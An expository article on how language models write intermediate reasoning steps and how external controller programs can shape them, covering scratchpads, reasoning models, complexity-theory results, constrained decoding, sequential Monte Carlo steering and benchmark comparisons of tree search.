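# Structured intermediate reasoning in language models and how external programs can steer it

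## How a language model writes intermediate steps and where a program can act on them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, such as a subtraction, a checklist, a database query or a few lines of code. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Because the steps are ordinary text, a program outside the network can request them in a certain order, limit their form, rewrite them, or carry one out itself. Such a program, called a controller, decides what the model reads, what it may write and what happens next. Developers build controllers to try to make answers more accurate, or easier to check and correct. Whether they succeed depends on how much the written steps influence the answer.

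### One token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every new token, the network processes the text so far and computes a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampling routine then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats until the routine picks a token that marks the end.

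The context is the text that the network processes at each turn. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's question, any accompanying documents, and everything the model has already written in its reply. Each step the model writes therefore becomes input to every later step, and so does any step that a program inserts into the reply, because its tokens enter the computation in the same way.

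Writing out intermediate steps helps because the network does a limited amount of computation per token. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot spend more computation on a hard sum than on an easy one if it has to answer immediately. They let the model write in a buffer, called a scratchpad, before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and finally 86. When it reaches the tens column, the carry is already in the context, so the network can look it up there and doesn't have to preserve it in its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a token.

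*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, need written steps for some tasks. Information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move from a later layer back to an earlier one. A result computed in the last layer can reach the first layer again only as a written token. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. Experimental designs that feed internal vectors back into the network could avoid this limit. The argument covers only tasks that need many steps in a row. On an easier task, the network may have the answer without the text, even if it goes on to write out steps.

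In their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how, when a model reuses its written steps, an early mistake can run through the rest of a solution while each later step still looks sensible on its own. Nye and colleagues, by contrast, had hoped that committing to a definite symbol would stop small inaccuracies from piling up. These views are compatible because writing a digit rounds away slight errors in the activations, but if the digit is wrong, the error carries into everything after it.

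### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one did better the larger they were. A few weeks later Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar behavior without training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt, and large models imitated them on new problems. At that time the method helped only at around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model it had trained to use a chain of thought by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the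 full model, o1, scored 74 percent on that year's AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, against 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail and released its model for public download. By October 2026 Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, were using reinforcement learning to make small models write their steps without prose, as a graph that a program can execute.

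In 2022, Wei and colleagues ran two tests of why the steps have to come before the answer. When they moved the reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it, accuracy fell back to about the level of prompts with no reasoning. The same happened when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, so extra tokens alone did not help those models.

A prompted chain of thought is part of the ordinary reply. The model writes it in the same stream of text as the answer when prompted with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Korbak and colleagues note that the training that makes replies look helpful and harmless also shapes these steps.

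A reasoning model writes a separate span of thinking before it replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose prompt template asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. During training, a rule-based program scored each attempt, giving equal weight to whether the answer was right and whether the tags were in place. The program compared mathematics answers with known solutions and ran tests on code. It did not score the quality of individual reasoning steps. Over the training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

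Released models can differ from R1-Zero in how their reasoning is trained and shown. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It also added a safety score that covered both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto o1's chain of thought if it wanted to use the text for monitoring. It also decided to show users a summary instead of the raw text. The separate reasoning span marks where the reasoning starts and stops, but a controller can use that boundary only if the model's provider gives it access.

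### One sum, four ways

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. The model in their example answers 27 when asked directly for the number of apples.

When the prompt includes worked examples, the model writes in free text that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answers 9.

The same steps can go into a fixed form. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, sets out the solution of an equation as a list of steps, each with an explanation and an output, and then a final answer. In that form the apples come out like this:

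```
{"steps": [
   {"explanation": "Take away the apples used for lunch",
    "output": "23 - 20 = 3"},
   {"explanation": "Add the apples bought",
    "output": "3 + 6 = 9"}],
 "final_answer": "9"}
```

A program can now find the second step without interpreting a paragraph. But the model still does the arithmetic, and "23 - 20 = 4" would fit the form equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) warns developers about such errors.

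In the fourth version the model writes the calculation and a program does it:

```
apples = 23
used = 20
bought = 6
answer = apples - used + bought
```

A Python interpreter runs these lines and returns 9, a number the model never writes. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of this delegation to a tool for word problems in *PAL*. When they put numbers of up to seven digits into school problems, accuracy with free-text reasoning fell sharply. Yet in 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the model had written nearly the same reasoning as for the small numbers, which suggests that it mainly struggled with the arithmetic. Delegation removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still make mistakes when it translates the problem into code. If it writes a minus sign by mistake, the interpreter will subtract the 6 apples instead of adding them.

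Senatorov and colleagues use a closely related structure, a graph in which each node is either a constant or an operation, and each operation lists the nodes it takes as inputs. The apple problem needs three constants, a subtraction and an addition, and a program computes the answer by evaluating each node after its inputs.

The form with its list of steps, the Python lines and the graph are all intermediate structures, meaning steps written in a fixed form that a program can read. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) adds rubrics, checklists, queries that verify a claim, and execution traces, which record the value of each variable as code runs. In schema-guided reasoning, a model has to fill in such a structure before it decides. This appeals to people because they expect to be able to intervene. For example, a teacher who corrects one entry in a grading rubric expects the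 grade to change accordingly.

### Where a controller can act

Cai and colleagues distinguish the model, which proposes a next step, from the controller, which can accept the step, check it, try alternatives, go back to an earlier point, or give up without an answer. The controller can act at five places.

- It can set the order and content of the calls to the model. One call might ask only for the quantities in the apple problem and another for the operations, and the controller chooses whether the second call includes the original question. It can also repeat a call and compare the results.
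- It can restrict the permitted tokens. In constrained decoding, a program works out before each token which ones the required grammar allows, and it sets the probability of all the others to zero. An opening brace can start the form above, for instance, but cannot come halfway through a field name.
- It can change the text of the reasoning. The controller pauses the model, inserts, deletes or replaces some words, and lets it carry on from the altered text. It can also cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer.
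- It can take over the computation of a step, as the Python interpreter does. A database, a search engine or a proof checker can fill the same role. The result usually goes back into the context for the model to use, though a controller may also return it directly as the answer.
- It can alter the activations. This requires access to the inside of the network, which researchers have with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The steps already written stay as they are, and any effect shows up in the tokens that follow.

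### What the evidence has to settle

For each of these controls, we can ask whether steering changes the answer, whether it improves the answer, and whether the answer depends on the step as written. It is easy to mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

Suppose a model is calculating 23 − 20 + 6, and a controller changes the line "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5" before letting it continue. If the model answers 11, its answer has changed from right to wrong and follows from the edited step. If it still answers 9, it has probably recalculated from the question, which remains in the context, without using the edited line. An answer of 14 would follow from neither the question nor the edit, perhaps because the incorrect line disrupted the model's calculation. A program that adds 6 to the value in the edited line, by contrast, always returns 11.

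The result a developer wants depends on the edit. The teacher who corrects a rubric wants the grade to follow the correction. Someone worried about corrupted steps would much rather the model went back to the question and answered 9.

The three questions also need different tests. To find out whether steering changes an answer, a researcher runs the same question with and without the control. Random sampling can change an answer even without steering, so the researcher either repeats the runs many times or, as Somov and colleagues did, always takes the most probable token. To test for improvement, the researcher needs questions with known answers and has to account for the number of model calls, because a controller that makes ten calls gets ten chances at the right answer instead of one. Dependence is the hardest to show, because it requires an edit whose correct consequence someone can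 work out in advance, like the 11 above.

Somov and colleagues found that writing a query before answering made models more accurate, although the answers mostly did not depend on the query in the way a person editing it would assume. The twelve models judged whether statements agreed with a table of data. Writing the query raised their average accuracy from 41 to 49 percent, but the answer matched the query both before and after an edit in only about 22 percent of cases.

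Faithfulness is the degree to which the answer depends on the steps the model wrote. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. If a model answers 11 to the altered apple problem, its answer is faithful to an invalid step.

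## What theory says that extra steps and outside control can do

Researchers can prove some things about written steps without running a model. Some proofs are about computing power, meaning which problems an idealised transformer with the best possible parameters could solve if it may write a given number of steps. Others use probability to show how a model's answers change when a controller blocks tokens or throws away drafts. These probability results apply to any model that picks its tokens from a probability distribution, regardless of how well it was trained.

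### Fixed depth and written steps

A transformer's fixed number of layers, which Nye and colleagues pointed to, limits how many computations it can do in a row before it produces a token. Theorists study this limit by comparing the network with a circuit made of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier ones. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may also use gates that take a majority vote over many inputs. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought tend to put them inside TC0.

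Tracking shuffled cups is probably outside TC0. Someone rearranges a row of five cups n times, and the question is whether every cup ends up where it started. A person would keep track of the current arrangement, which depends each time on the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot solve this for every n if it has to answer immediately. Their proof assumes the standard conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the model can write about n tokens before answering, a fixed number of layers is enough.

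Their construction uses the text as a memory for the values in a circuit. For any circuit with T gates, numbered so that each gate comes after its inputs, the transformer writes one token per gate, giving that gate's value. The position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each token's place in the text, stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it needs. Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, fetches the two values. The rest of the network computes the AND, OR or NOT and writes the result as the next token. Writing a value down resets its depth to zero, because the next step reads it as a single input token even if computing it took a thousand gates in a row. So with T written steps, a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates. A row of dots holds no such values, which is how Li and colleagues explain why dots did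 not help the models Wei and colleagues tested.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with memory of about log n |
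| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, such as the cup problem, but nothing that needs memory beyond about n |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because a short chain has few possible versions. If the model writes log n tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are only n possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one whose tokens all match what the model would have written. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that, for the kinds of arithmetic they analysed, such short chains leave the model in the same complexity class as no chain. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

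The result in the last row of the table depends on a transformer imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and changes its internal state by fixed rules. Merrill and Sabharwal let each token record one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text never contains the whole tape, so to find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the past movements to get the head's position and then retrieves the most recent token written there. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t in roughly n² + t² time, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. So with polynomially many steps, neither can do more than the other. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that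 many steps is probably impractical.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this sort. On compositions of five-element permutations, models that had to answer immediately mostly stayed near 20 percent accuracy, the rate for guessing among five options. Models trained to write the partial results learned the task well. To check whether the extra training information explained the difference, the researchers gave other models the partial results as training targets but did not let them write these down before answering. Those models still could not do the task well, so the benefit came from being able to reuse the written results.

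### Recursive calls with short contexts

A long chain of thought has to fit into the context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can avoid this limit by calling itself. When the model writes a subproblem between two special markers, a simple controller pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the subproblem. The model works in the new context and may make further calls from it. When it marks an answer for return, the controller deletes the working and adds only the answer to the paused context. The network processes one short context at a time, while the paused ones stay in ordinary storage.

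They trained a model to solve logic puzzles this way. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. The model sets one more variable and makes a call with that value added. If the answer is "No", it tries the opposite value. Each call has its own context, which holds the puzzle and the values chosen so far, so a long search is split into small decisions.

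The theory compares three arrangements with the same context length limit S, where S is at least the input length.

- With a single chain of thought that has to fit inside the context, the model can solve only problems that take a computer roughly S² time or less.
- If the controller regularly replaces old text with a summary, the model can solve any problem that a computer can solve with S memory, however long it takes. Yang and colleagues proved that no method that keeps to a single sequence can do better, and that recursion limited to a fixed number of levels has the same power.
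- With unlimited nesting, the model can solve any problem that takes a computer up to 2 to the power of a multiple of S time. That is exponentially more than a single chain can do.

Short contexts can carry such long computations because large numbers take few digits to write. A context might hold the question of what a Turing machine's tape contains at position p after step t. The answer depends on a few facts about step t − 1, and the model can get each with a call. Apart from the input, the context has to hold only p and t, which each have about a hundred binary digits even if the machine runs for 2^100 steps.

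Recursion reduces the working context needed, but it can take much longer. The calls may have to nest exponentially deep, and the system may compute the same fact repeatedly unless it stores earlier answers. Each call must also read whatever its subproblem depends on, so recursion alone does not help to find one sentence in a long document. A wrong answer from a call still reaches the context above it, though mistakes in the deleted working disappear if they did not affect the answer.

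Yang and colleagues also considered more elaborate controllers, meaning any fixed program that decides what to send to models and tools, edits the text that comes back, and starts further runs of itself. If each run can store only S symbols, and the models and tools need at most exponential time in S and memory proportional to S, no such program can solve a wider class of problems than the plain call-and-return scheme. This result covers only which problems are solvable in principle, so a more elaborate controller may still need less computation or make fewer mistakes.

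A model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on easy and medium logic puzzles, solved 98 percent of the easy ones, 95 percent of the medium ones and 64 percent of the hard ones, where guessing gives 50 percent. A model can therefore learn this form of recursion, but this one was far from searching reliably on hard puzzles.

### What a model learns when it sees less

Short contexts may also change which rule a model learns in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare two learners trained on the same solved problems. One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The full-trace learner reads all calls and returns in one sequence. The recursive learner reads only the active context, so it does not see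 the surrounding expression while it works on double(2).

The proofs assume that the correct next token depends only on the active context, and that each learner picks the rule that fits all its training examples and takes the fewest bits to describe. The second assumption idealises the preference for simple solutions that researchers often attribute to neural networks.

If the test problems come from the same source as the training problems, a recursive learner that sees only the active context has little advantage over a transformer that reads the full trace. The guarantee on a learner's error gets weaker as the correct rule gets longer and stronger as the number of examples grows. The transformer can work out which context is active and apply the recursive learner's rule to it. This takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant, so the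 two guarantees differ by little more than a constant factor.

The full-trace learner can fail when the test problems differ in kind from the training problems. Suppose that in every training example some inner call happens to return the final answer. The learner can then copy that value, and copying may be a shorter rule than calculating. Yang and colleagues proved that if the full-trace learner has found a rule shorter than any rule that fits the examples from the active context alone, then there is at least one subproblem that it handled correctly inside a training trace but gets wrong when that subproblem stands by itself.

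The proof is by contradiction. If the learned rule gave the same answers for all those subproblems standing alone, it would itself be a rule that works from the active context. This is impossible because the learned rule is shorter than the shortest such rule.

The recursive learner cannot make this mistake, since it never sees the surrounding text. If it has learned the right output for a context, it will produce that output in any larger problem where the same context comes up. The guarantee does not cover subproblems absent from the training data. The researchers also did not prove that shortcuts exist in any particular data; they proved only what follows if a learner finds one.

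They tested the idea on arithmetic expressions like the one above, using small six-layer transformers. On traces 1.5 to 2 times the maximum training length, the recursive model got 99.6 percent right and the full-trace model 14.2 percent. In another test, they planted a value that matched the answer throughout training but not afterward. The full-trace model got 7 percent right and gave the planted value 92.7 percent of the time, while the recursive model got 87.3 percent right.

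This is a limited argument for having controllers give each subproblem a fresh context. The models in these tests had trained on isolated contexts from the start, so a model trained on ordinary text may not benefit when a controller hides the rest of the problem. Hiding information that the subproblem depends on will do harm.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

The remaining proofs take the model as it is and ask what a controller does to its probabilities. When constrained decoding sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero, the remaining ones usually add up to less than 1, so the controller divides each of them by their sum, Z:

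```
P_masked(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z    if the token is permitted
                              = 0                             if it is not

Z = the sum of P(token | text so far) over all permitted tokens
```

The probability of a whole text Y is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens. If every token in the text is permitted, masking divides each factor by the Z of that step:

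```
P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

Two texts with the same original probability can therefore have very different masked probabilities. Suppose a model starts its text with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. Suppose also that each start has only one valid ending, which is a single token. The model produces that ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

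The mask permits both A and B as the first token, because either can still lead to a valid text. Z is 1, so the first-token probabilities don't change and 90 percent of texts start with A. At the second token, the mask blocks every invalid ending, so all texts are valid.

We can instead let the same model write without a mask and keep only the valid texts. The model writes a valid text starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correct split among valid texts is 50/50. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. Masking gives 90/10 because it picks the first token without accounting for how likely the model is to finish the text validly.

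The same thing happens in real text. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using words longer than five letters. With token masking, one continuation was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but the model then couldn't finish the word without exceeding the limit.

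### Steering with several drafts at once

A controller can condition on validity by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid text. In the example with A and B, 18 percent of unmasked texts are valid, so the model needs between five and six attempts on average to produce a valid one. A long text and a strict rule could require an enormous number of attempts. Sequential Monte Carlo, the method that Lew and colleagues adapted to language models, applies the correction while the model is still writing the texts. The controller keeps a set of partial texts and repeats three operations.

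1. Propose. The model extends each partial text by a token, usually with the mask on.
2. Weight. The controller multiplies each text's weight, which starts at 1, by the Z of that step. A text loses weight if the mask had to block much of what the model wanted to write next.
3. Resample. The controller picks a new set of texts in proportion to their weights, which drops many of the light ones and favours the heavy ones.

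If the controller in the example runs 100 partial texts, about 90 start with A and 10 with B. The mask has blocked nothing at the first token, so every weight is still 1. At the second token, the tokens the mask allows have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The total weight is therefore 90 × 0.1 = 9 for the A texts and 10 × 0.9 = 9 for the B texts. If the controller then draws 100 new texts in proportion to weight, about 50 will start with A and 50 with B. Each B text appears about five times in the new set, and nearly half of the A texts are gone.

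The weights also restore the right proportions for longer texts. Masking divides a text's probability by Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT, and the weights multiply it by the same product, which leaves the model's original probability. The controller could also propose tokens without a mask and give each text a weight of 1 if it is still valid and 0 if it isn't. This method has the same target, but in the example it would throw away about 82 of the 100 texts at the second token. Lew and colleagues point out that the method needs less computation when the weights vary less.

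With a limited number of texts, the result is only approximate. If the controller draws five first tokens, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them is B, and weighting cannot add a text that the model never proposed. Lew and colleagues' version tries several extensions of each partial text, then reduces the set in a way that avoids filling it with duplicates. Because the texts share many of their opening words, it also stores the network's computations for those words and reuses them.

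Lew and colleagues wrote LLaMPPL, a Python library, to make the method easier to use. A programmer describes one step of writing, such as "sample a token" or "require that this word has at most five letters", and the library works out the proposals and weights. The condition can be anything a program can compute or score. For instance, it can favour a continuation that is likely under two prompts at once, by weighting each token the model samples under one prompt by its probability under the other. Lew and colleagues demonstrated this but reported no accuracy measurements. In a later system, DisCIPL, a language model writes the steering program itself.

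Conditioning on validity excludes invalid texts but does not change the relative probabilities of the valid ones. If a wrong answer satisfies the rule and is more probable under the model than the right answer, it remains more probable even with perfect conditioning.

### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Although masking distorts the proportions, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that under certain conditions it never makes the correct answer less likely. They assume that the prompt is the same with and without the mask, and that the model has already written its reasoning, which stays fixed. They also assume that the mask applies only to the answer, permits the correct answer, and leaves at least one token that the model could write at every step.

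The proof uses the formula for a whole text, in which the masked probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT. Each Z is the sum of some of the probabilities in a list that totals 1, so no Z can be greater than 1, and neither can their product. Dividing by that product therefore never lowers the probability of the correct answer. If the mask blocks any token that the model gave a nonzero probability on the way to the correct answer, at least one Z is below 1 and the correct answer becomes strictly more likely.

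In the example with A and B, masking raises the probability of the valid text that starts with A from 0.09 to 0.9, and of the one that starts with B from 0.09 to 0.1. Neither probability falls, so the theorem holds whichever text is correct. But if the correct text starts with B, its probability rises far less than that of the wrong text. The theorem compares masking with a single unmasked attempt in which an invalid text counts as wrong. When the correct text starts with B, a controller that retries without the mask until it gets a valid text would be right 50 percent of the time, against 10 percent with the mask.

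The effect of a mask on accuracy also depends on which answers count as correct. Nguyen and colleagues count any answer that the program cannot read as wrong, even if its meaning is right. Suppose the correct answer is 9, and a model would answer "nine" with probability 0.6, "9" with 0.1 and "8" with 0.3. If the mask permits only digits, the probability of "9" rises from 0.1 to 0.25, as the theorem requires. But for a human reader who also accepts "nine", accuracy falls from 70 percent to 25 percent.

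The gain is larger when the mask contains more information about the answer. A mask that only requires quotation marks and brackets has almost no effect on a model that already writes them. One that requires a whole number from 0 to 999, the range of answers on the AIME, removes answers that cannot be right. Nguyen and colleagues, whose experiments a later section covers, attribute most of the reported losses from required formats to differences in the prompts, and the theorem does not apply when the prompt changes.

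It also gives no guarantee once the mask covers the reasoning. The model can usually reach the correct answer through many chains of thought, and its accuracy is the total probability of all pairs of a chain and a correct answer. By the same argument as before, the mask never lowers the probability of a pair it permits, but it reduces the probability of each pair it forbids to zero, so accuracy can rise or fall. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases.

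- The mask forbids every pair of good reasoning and correct answer. Accuracy is then zero.
- The mask permits only such pairs. Accuracy is then perfect, but to write such a mask, someone would have to know the answer already.
- The mask permits some good pairs and some bad ones. This is the usual case in practice, and accuracy may rise or fall.

A mask can lower a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model reasons at length 80 percent of the time and is right in 90 percent of those cases. The other 20 percent of the time, it reasons briefly and is right in half. Its overall accuracy is 72 + 10 = 82 percent. A mask that permits only brief reasoning raises the share of brief, correct solutions from 10 percent to 50 percent, but lowers overall accuracy from 82 percent to 50 percent.

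A strict enough mask can remove the entire benefit of written steps. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model loses computing power if its output grammar permits only a finite set of answers and leaves no room for reasoning. The model would have to answer a problem like the five cups immediately, and its fixed number of layers would not be enough for long inputs.

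### From possible networks to trained ones

The positive results on computing power show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Their limits on what a transformer can do, however, also apply to trained models that fit their assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also relies on a slightly modified transformer design and an idealised form of attention. The circuit result of Li and colleagues permits a different network for every input length, whereas a developer trains one model for all lengths.

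The limits apply to inputs that grow without bound. Even if a proof shows that a network without written steps must eventually fail on the cup problem, the network may still answer correctly for ten or twenty shuffles. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) warns against inferring what a trained model has learned from what its architecture can do in theory, and against treating a trained model's failure as proof that the task is impossible for its architecture.

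Proofs of this kind also cannot show whether a trained model uses the steps it writes. In Li and colleagues' construction, the network has to read the earlier values, so editing one changes every later value that depends on it. A trained model may write the same values but get its answer another way. Boman cites earlier work in which transformers reproduced the results of step-by-step machines through shallow shortcuts. The masking theorem does apply to trained models, since it needs only their probabilities, but it takes the reasoning as given and does not show whether the answer depends on it.

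Boman suggests an experiment to find out. Researchers would compare the model's direct answer to a question with its answers to the same question after its own reasoning, after correct reasoning that they insert, after that inserted reasoning with one small error, and after irrelevant text of the same length.

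## Benchmark comparisons of programs that split problems and search among partial solutions

Researchers have compared models' benchmark scores with and without three kinds of control program: those that split a task into fixed sub-questions, those that search among partial solutions, and those that run code the model has written. Models usually score higher with these programs. But many of the programs make far more model calls than the baseline, and researchers often build part of the solution into them, so a higher score does not by itself mean that the model reasoned better.

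### Splitting a task into fixed sub-questions

In the simplest design, a programmer decides in advance which sub-questions a task needs. The program prompts the model with one sub-question and the information needed to answer it, then stores the reply in a variable. It builds each later prompt from the stored values until a reply answers the original question. Unlike Yang and colleagues' recursive models, which choose their own subproblems, this design keeps the plan in the program and gives the model one sub-question at a time.

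In *Large Language Model Programs*, Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) built a program of this kind to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Could the members of The Police perform lawful arrests?" The program had to find useful paragraphs in a large collection, then reason from them. It used OPT-175B, a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

When asked whether a paragraph was relevant, the model was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. So the program instead ranked paragraphs by the probability the model assigned to the question after reading each one. With one relevant paragraph among 100, the top-ranked paragraph was correct for 79 percent of questions. This ranking needed an external program because a model cannot access its own probabilities while it writes.

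The program generated the reasoning one step at a time, with a single paragraph in the context. It tried several paragraphs and ranked steps higher if they became more probable when the model could see both the paragraph and the question. It then continued from the highest-ranked chain. In the question about The Police, the model identified the band members, then wrote that they were not police officers, and then that they could not make lawful arrests.

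On 918 questions, the model scored 50.3 percent when it answered immediately, 60.1 percent with a chain of thought and 66.4 percent with the search program, which Schlag and colleagues describe as a 6.4 percent improvement. However, the chain-of-thought baseline apparently had no paragraphs to read. When they put the necessary facts in the prompt, the model scored 81 percent without search. The program's gain may therefore come mostly from the extra information.

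### Searching a tree of partial solutions

A fixed sequence of sub-questions has no way to recover from a bad early choice. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had a controller keep several partial solutions and drop the unpromising ones. Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The controller repeats three operations:

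1. Propose. The model lists possible next equations for each partial solution, with the numbers that would remain.
2. Score. The model judges three times whether those numbers can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. Select. The controller keeps the five best partial solutions and discards the rest.

After three rounds only one number is left, and the model writes out the full expression. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a backtracking search. The controller fills in the most promising word at each step until the model judges that a remaining clue can no longer be filled, then returns to the previous position and tries another word.

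They ran GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single chains had failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24 and the chains could not go back to redo that step.

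The crosswords give more specific evidence for backtracking. The search filled in 60 percent of words correctly with backtracking and 20 percent without it. The scoring step sometimes hurt results because GPT-4 misclassified rare words as errors and rejected correct solutions. In the Game of 24, good proposals mattered more than good scoring. The system solved 64 percent of games when GPT-4 proposed the equations and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, but 31 percent when the roles were reversed.

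The search made little difference on more ordinary questions. Yao and colleagues tried a general version on 100 school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 86 to 90 percent, and on 100 questions from the dataset Schlag and colleagues had used, where it rose from 82 to 83 percent. With so few questions, these gains could be due to chance.

### Equal computation

The 74 percent and the 4 percent in the table come from methods that use very different numbers of model calls. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the tree search visited about 70 partial solutions per game and needed four model calls for each. That is about 280 calls per game, compared with one for a chain of thought.

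A fairer baseline is the 100 chains, for which the model generated 6,700 tokens per game, compared with 5,500 for the tree search. Yao and colleagues treat this baseline as idealised because it relies on knowing which answer is correct. But a developer could use it for the Game of 24, where any program can check whether an expression uses the four numbers and equals 24. The same 100 chains solve 9 percent of games if the controller takes the most common answer and 49 percent if it checks every answer. Checking the sampled answers therefore gives much of the improvement over a single chain without a tree search.

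The tree still adds 25 points, and more sampling would probably close this gap only slowly. If every game were equally hard and each chain had a 4 percent chance of solving it, 100 chains would solve 98 percent of games. They actually solved half that many, so there must be many games that the model almost never solves in a single pass.

The costs that Yao and colleagues report are not quite consistent with their token counts. They give $0.74 per game for the tree search and $0.47 for the 100 chains, but at the token prices that fit their two sampling baselines, the tokens they list for the tree search would cost only about $0.37. Either the reported cost is too high or the token count is too low. If the token count is too low, the tree search used more computation than the 100 chains.

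Later work has made the search faster and less expensive. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, ran Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 games. With calls made one at a time, it took 782 seconds and cost 29.6 cents per game. Running independent calls at the same time cut the time to 31 seconds. Also reusing earlier replies, including those from other games, reduced the time to 22 seconds and the cost to 16.1 cents. The savings from reuse depend on how often calls repeat. When the task was to sort 128 numbers, no calls repeated, so reuse saved nothing.

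Fricke and colleagues also ran Graph of Thoughts, in which a step can combine several earlier results, whereas each step in a tree continues from only one. Sorting the 128 numbers cost 5.0 cents with the graph and 15.9 cents with the tree. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports another tree method that solved 81 percent of Game of 24 puzzles with 15,300 tokens each. The paper allowed this method two independent runs per puzzle because the two runs together still used fewer tokens on average than Tree of Thoughts. Yet 15,300 is well over twice the number Yao and colleagues listed for Tree of Thoughts, so token counts from different papers are hard to compare.

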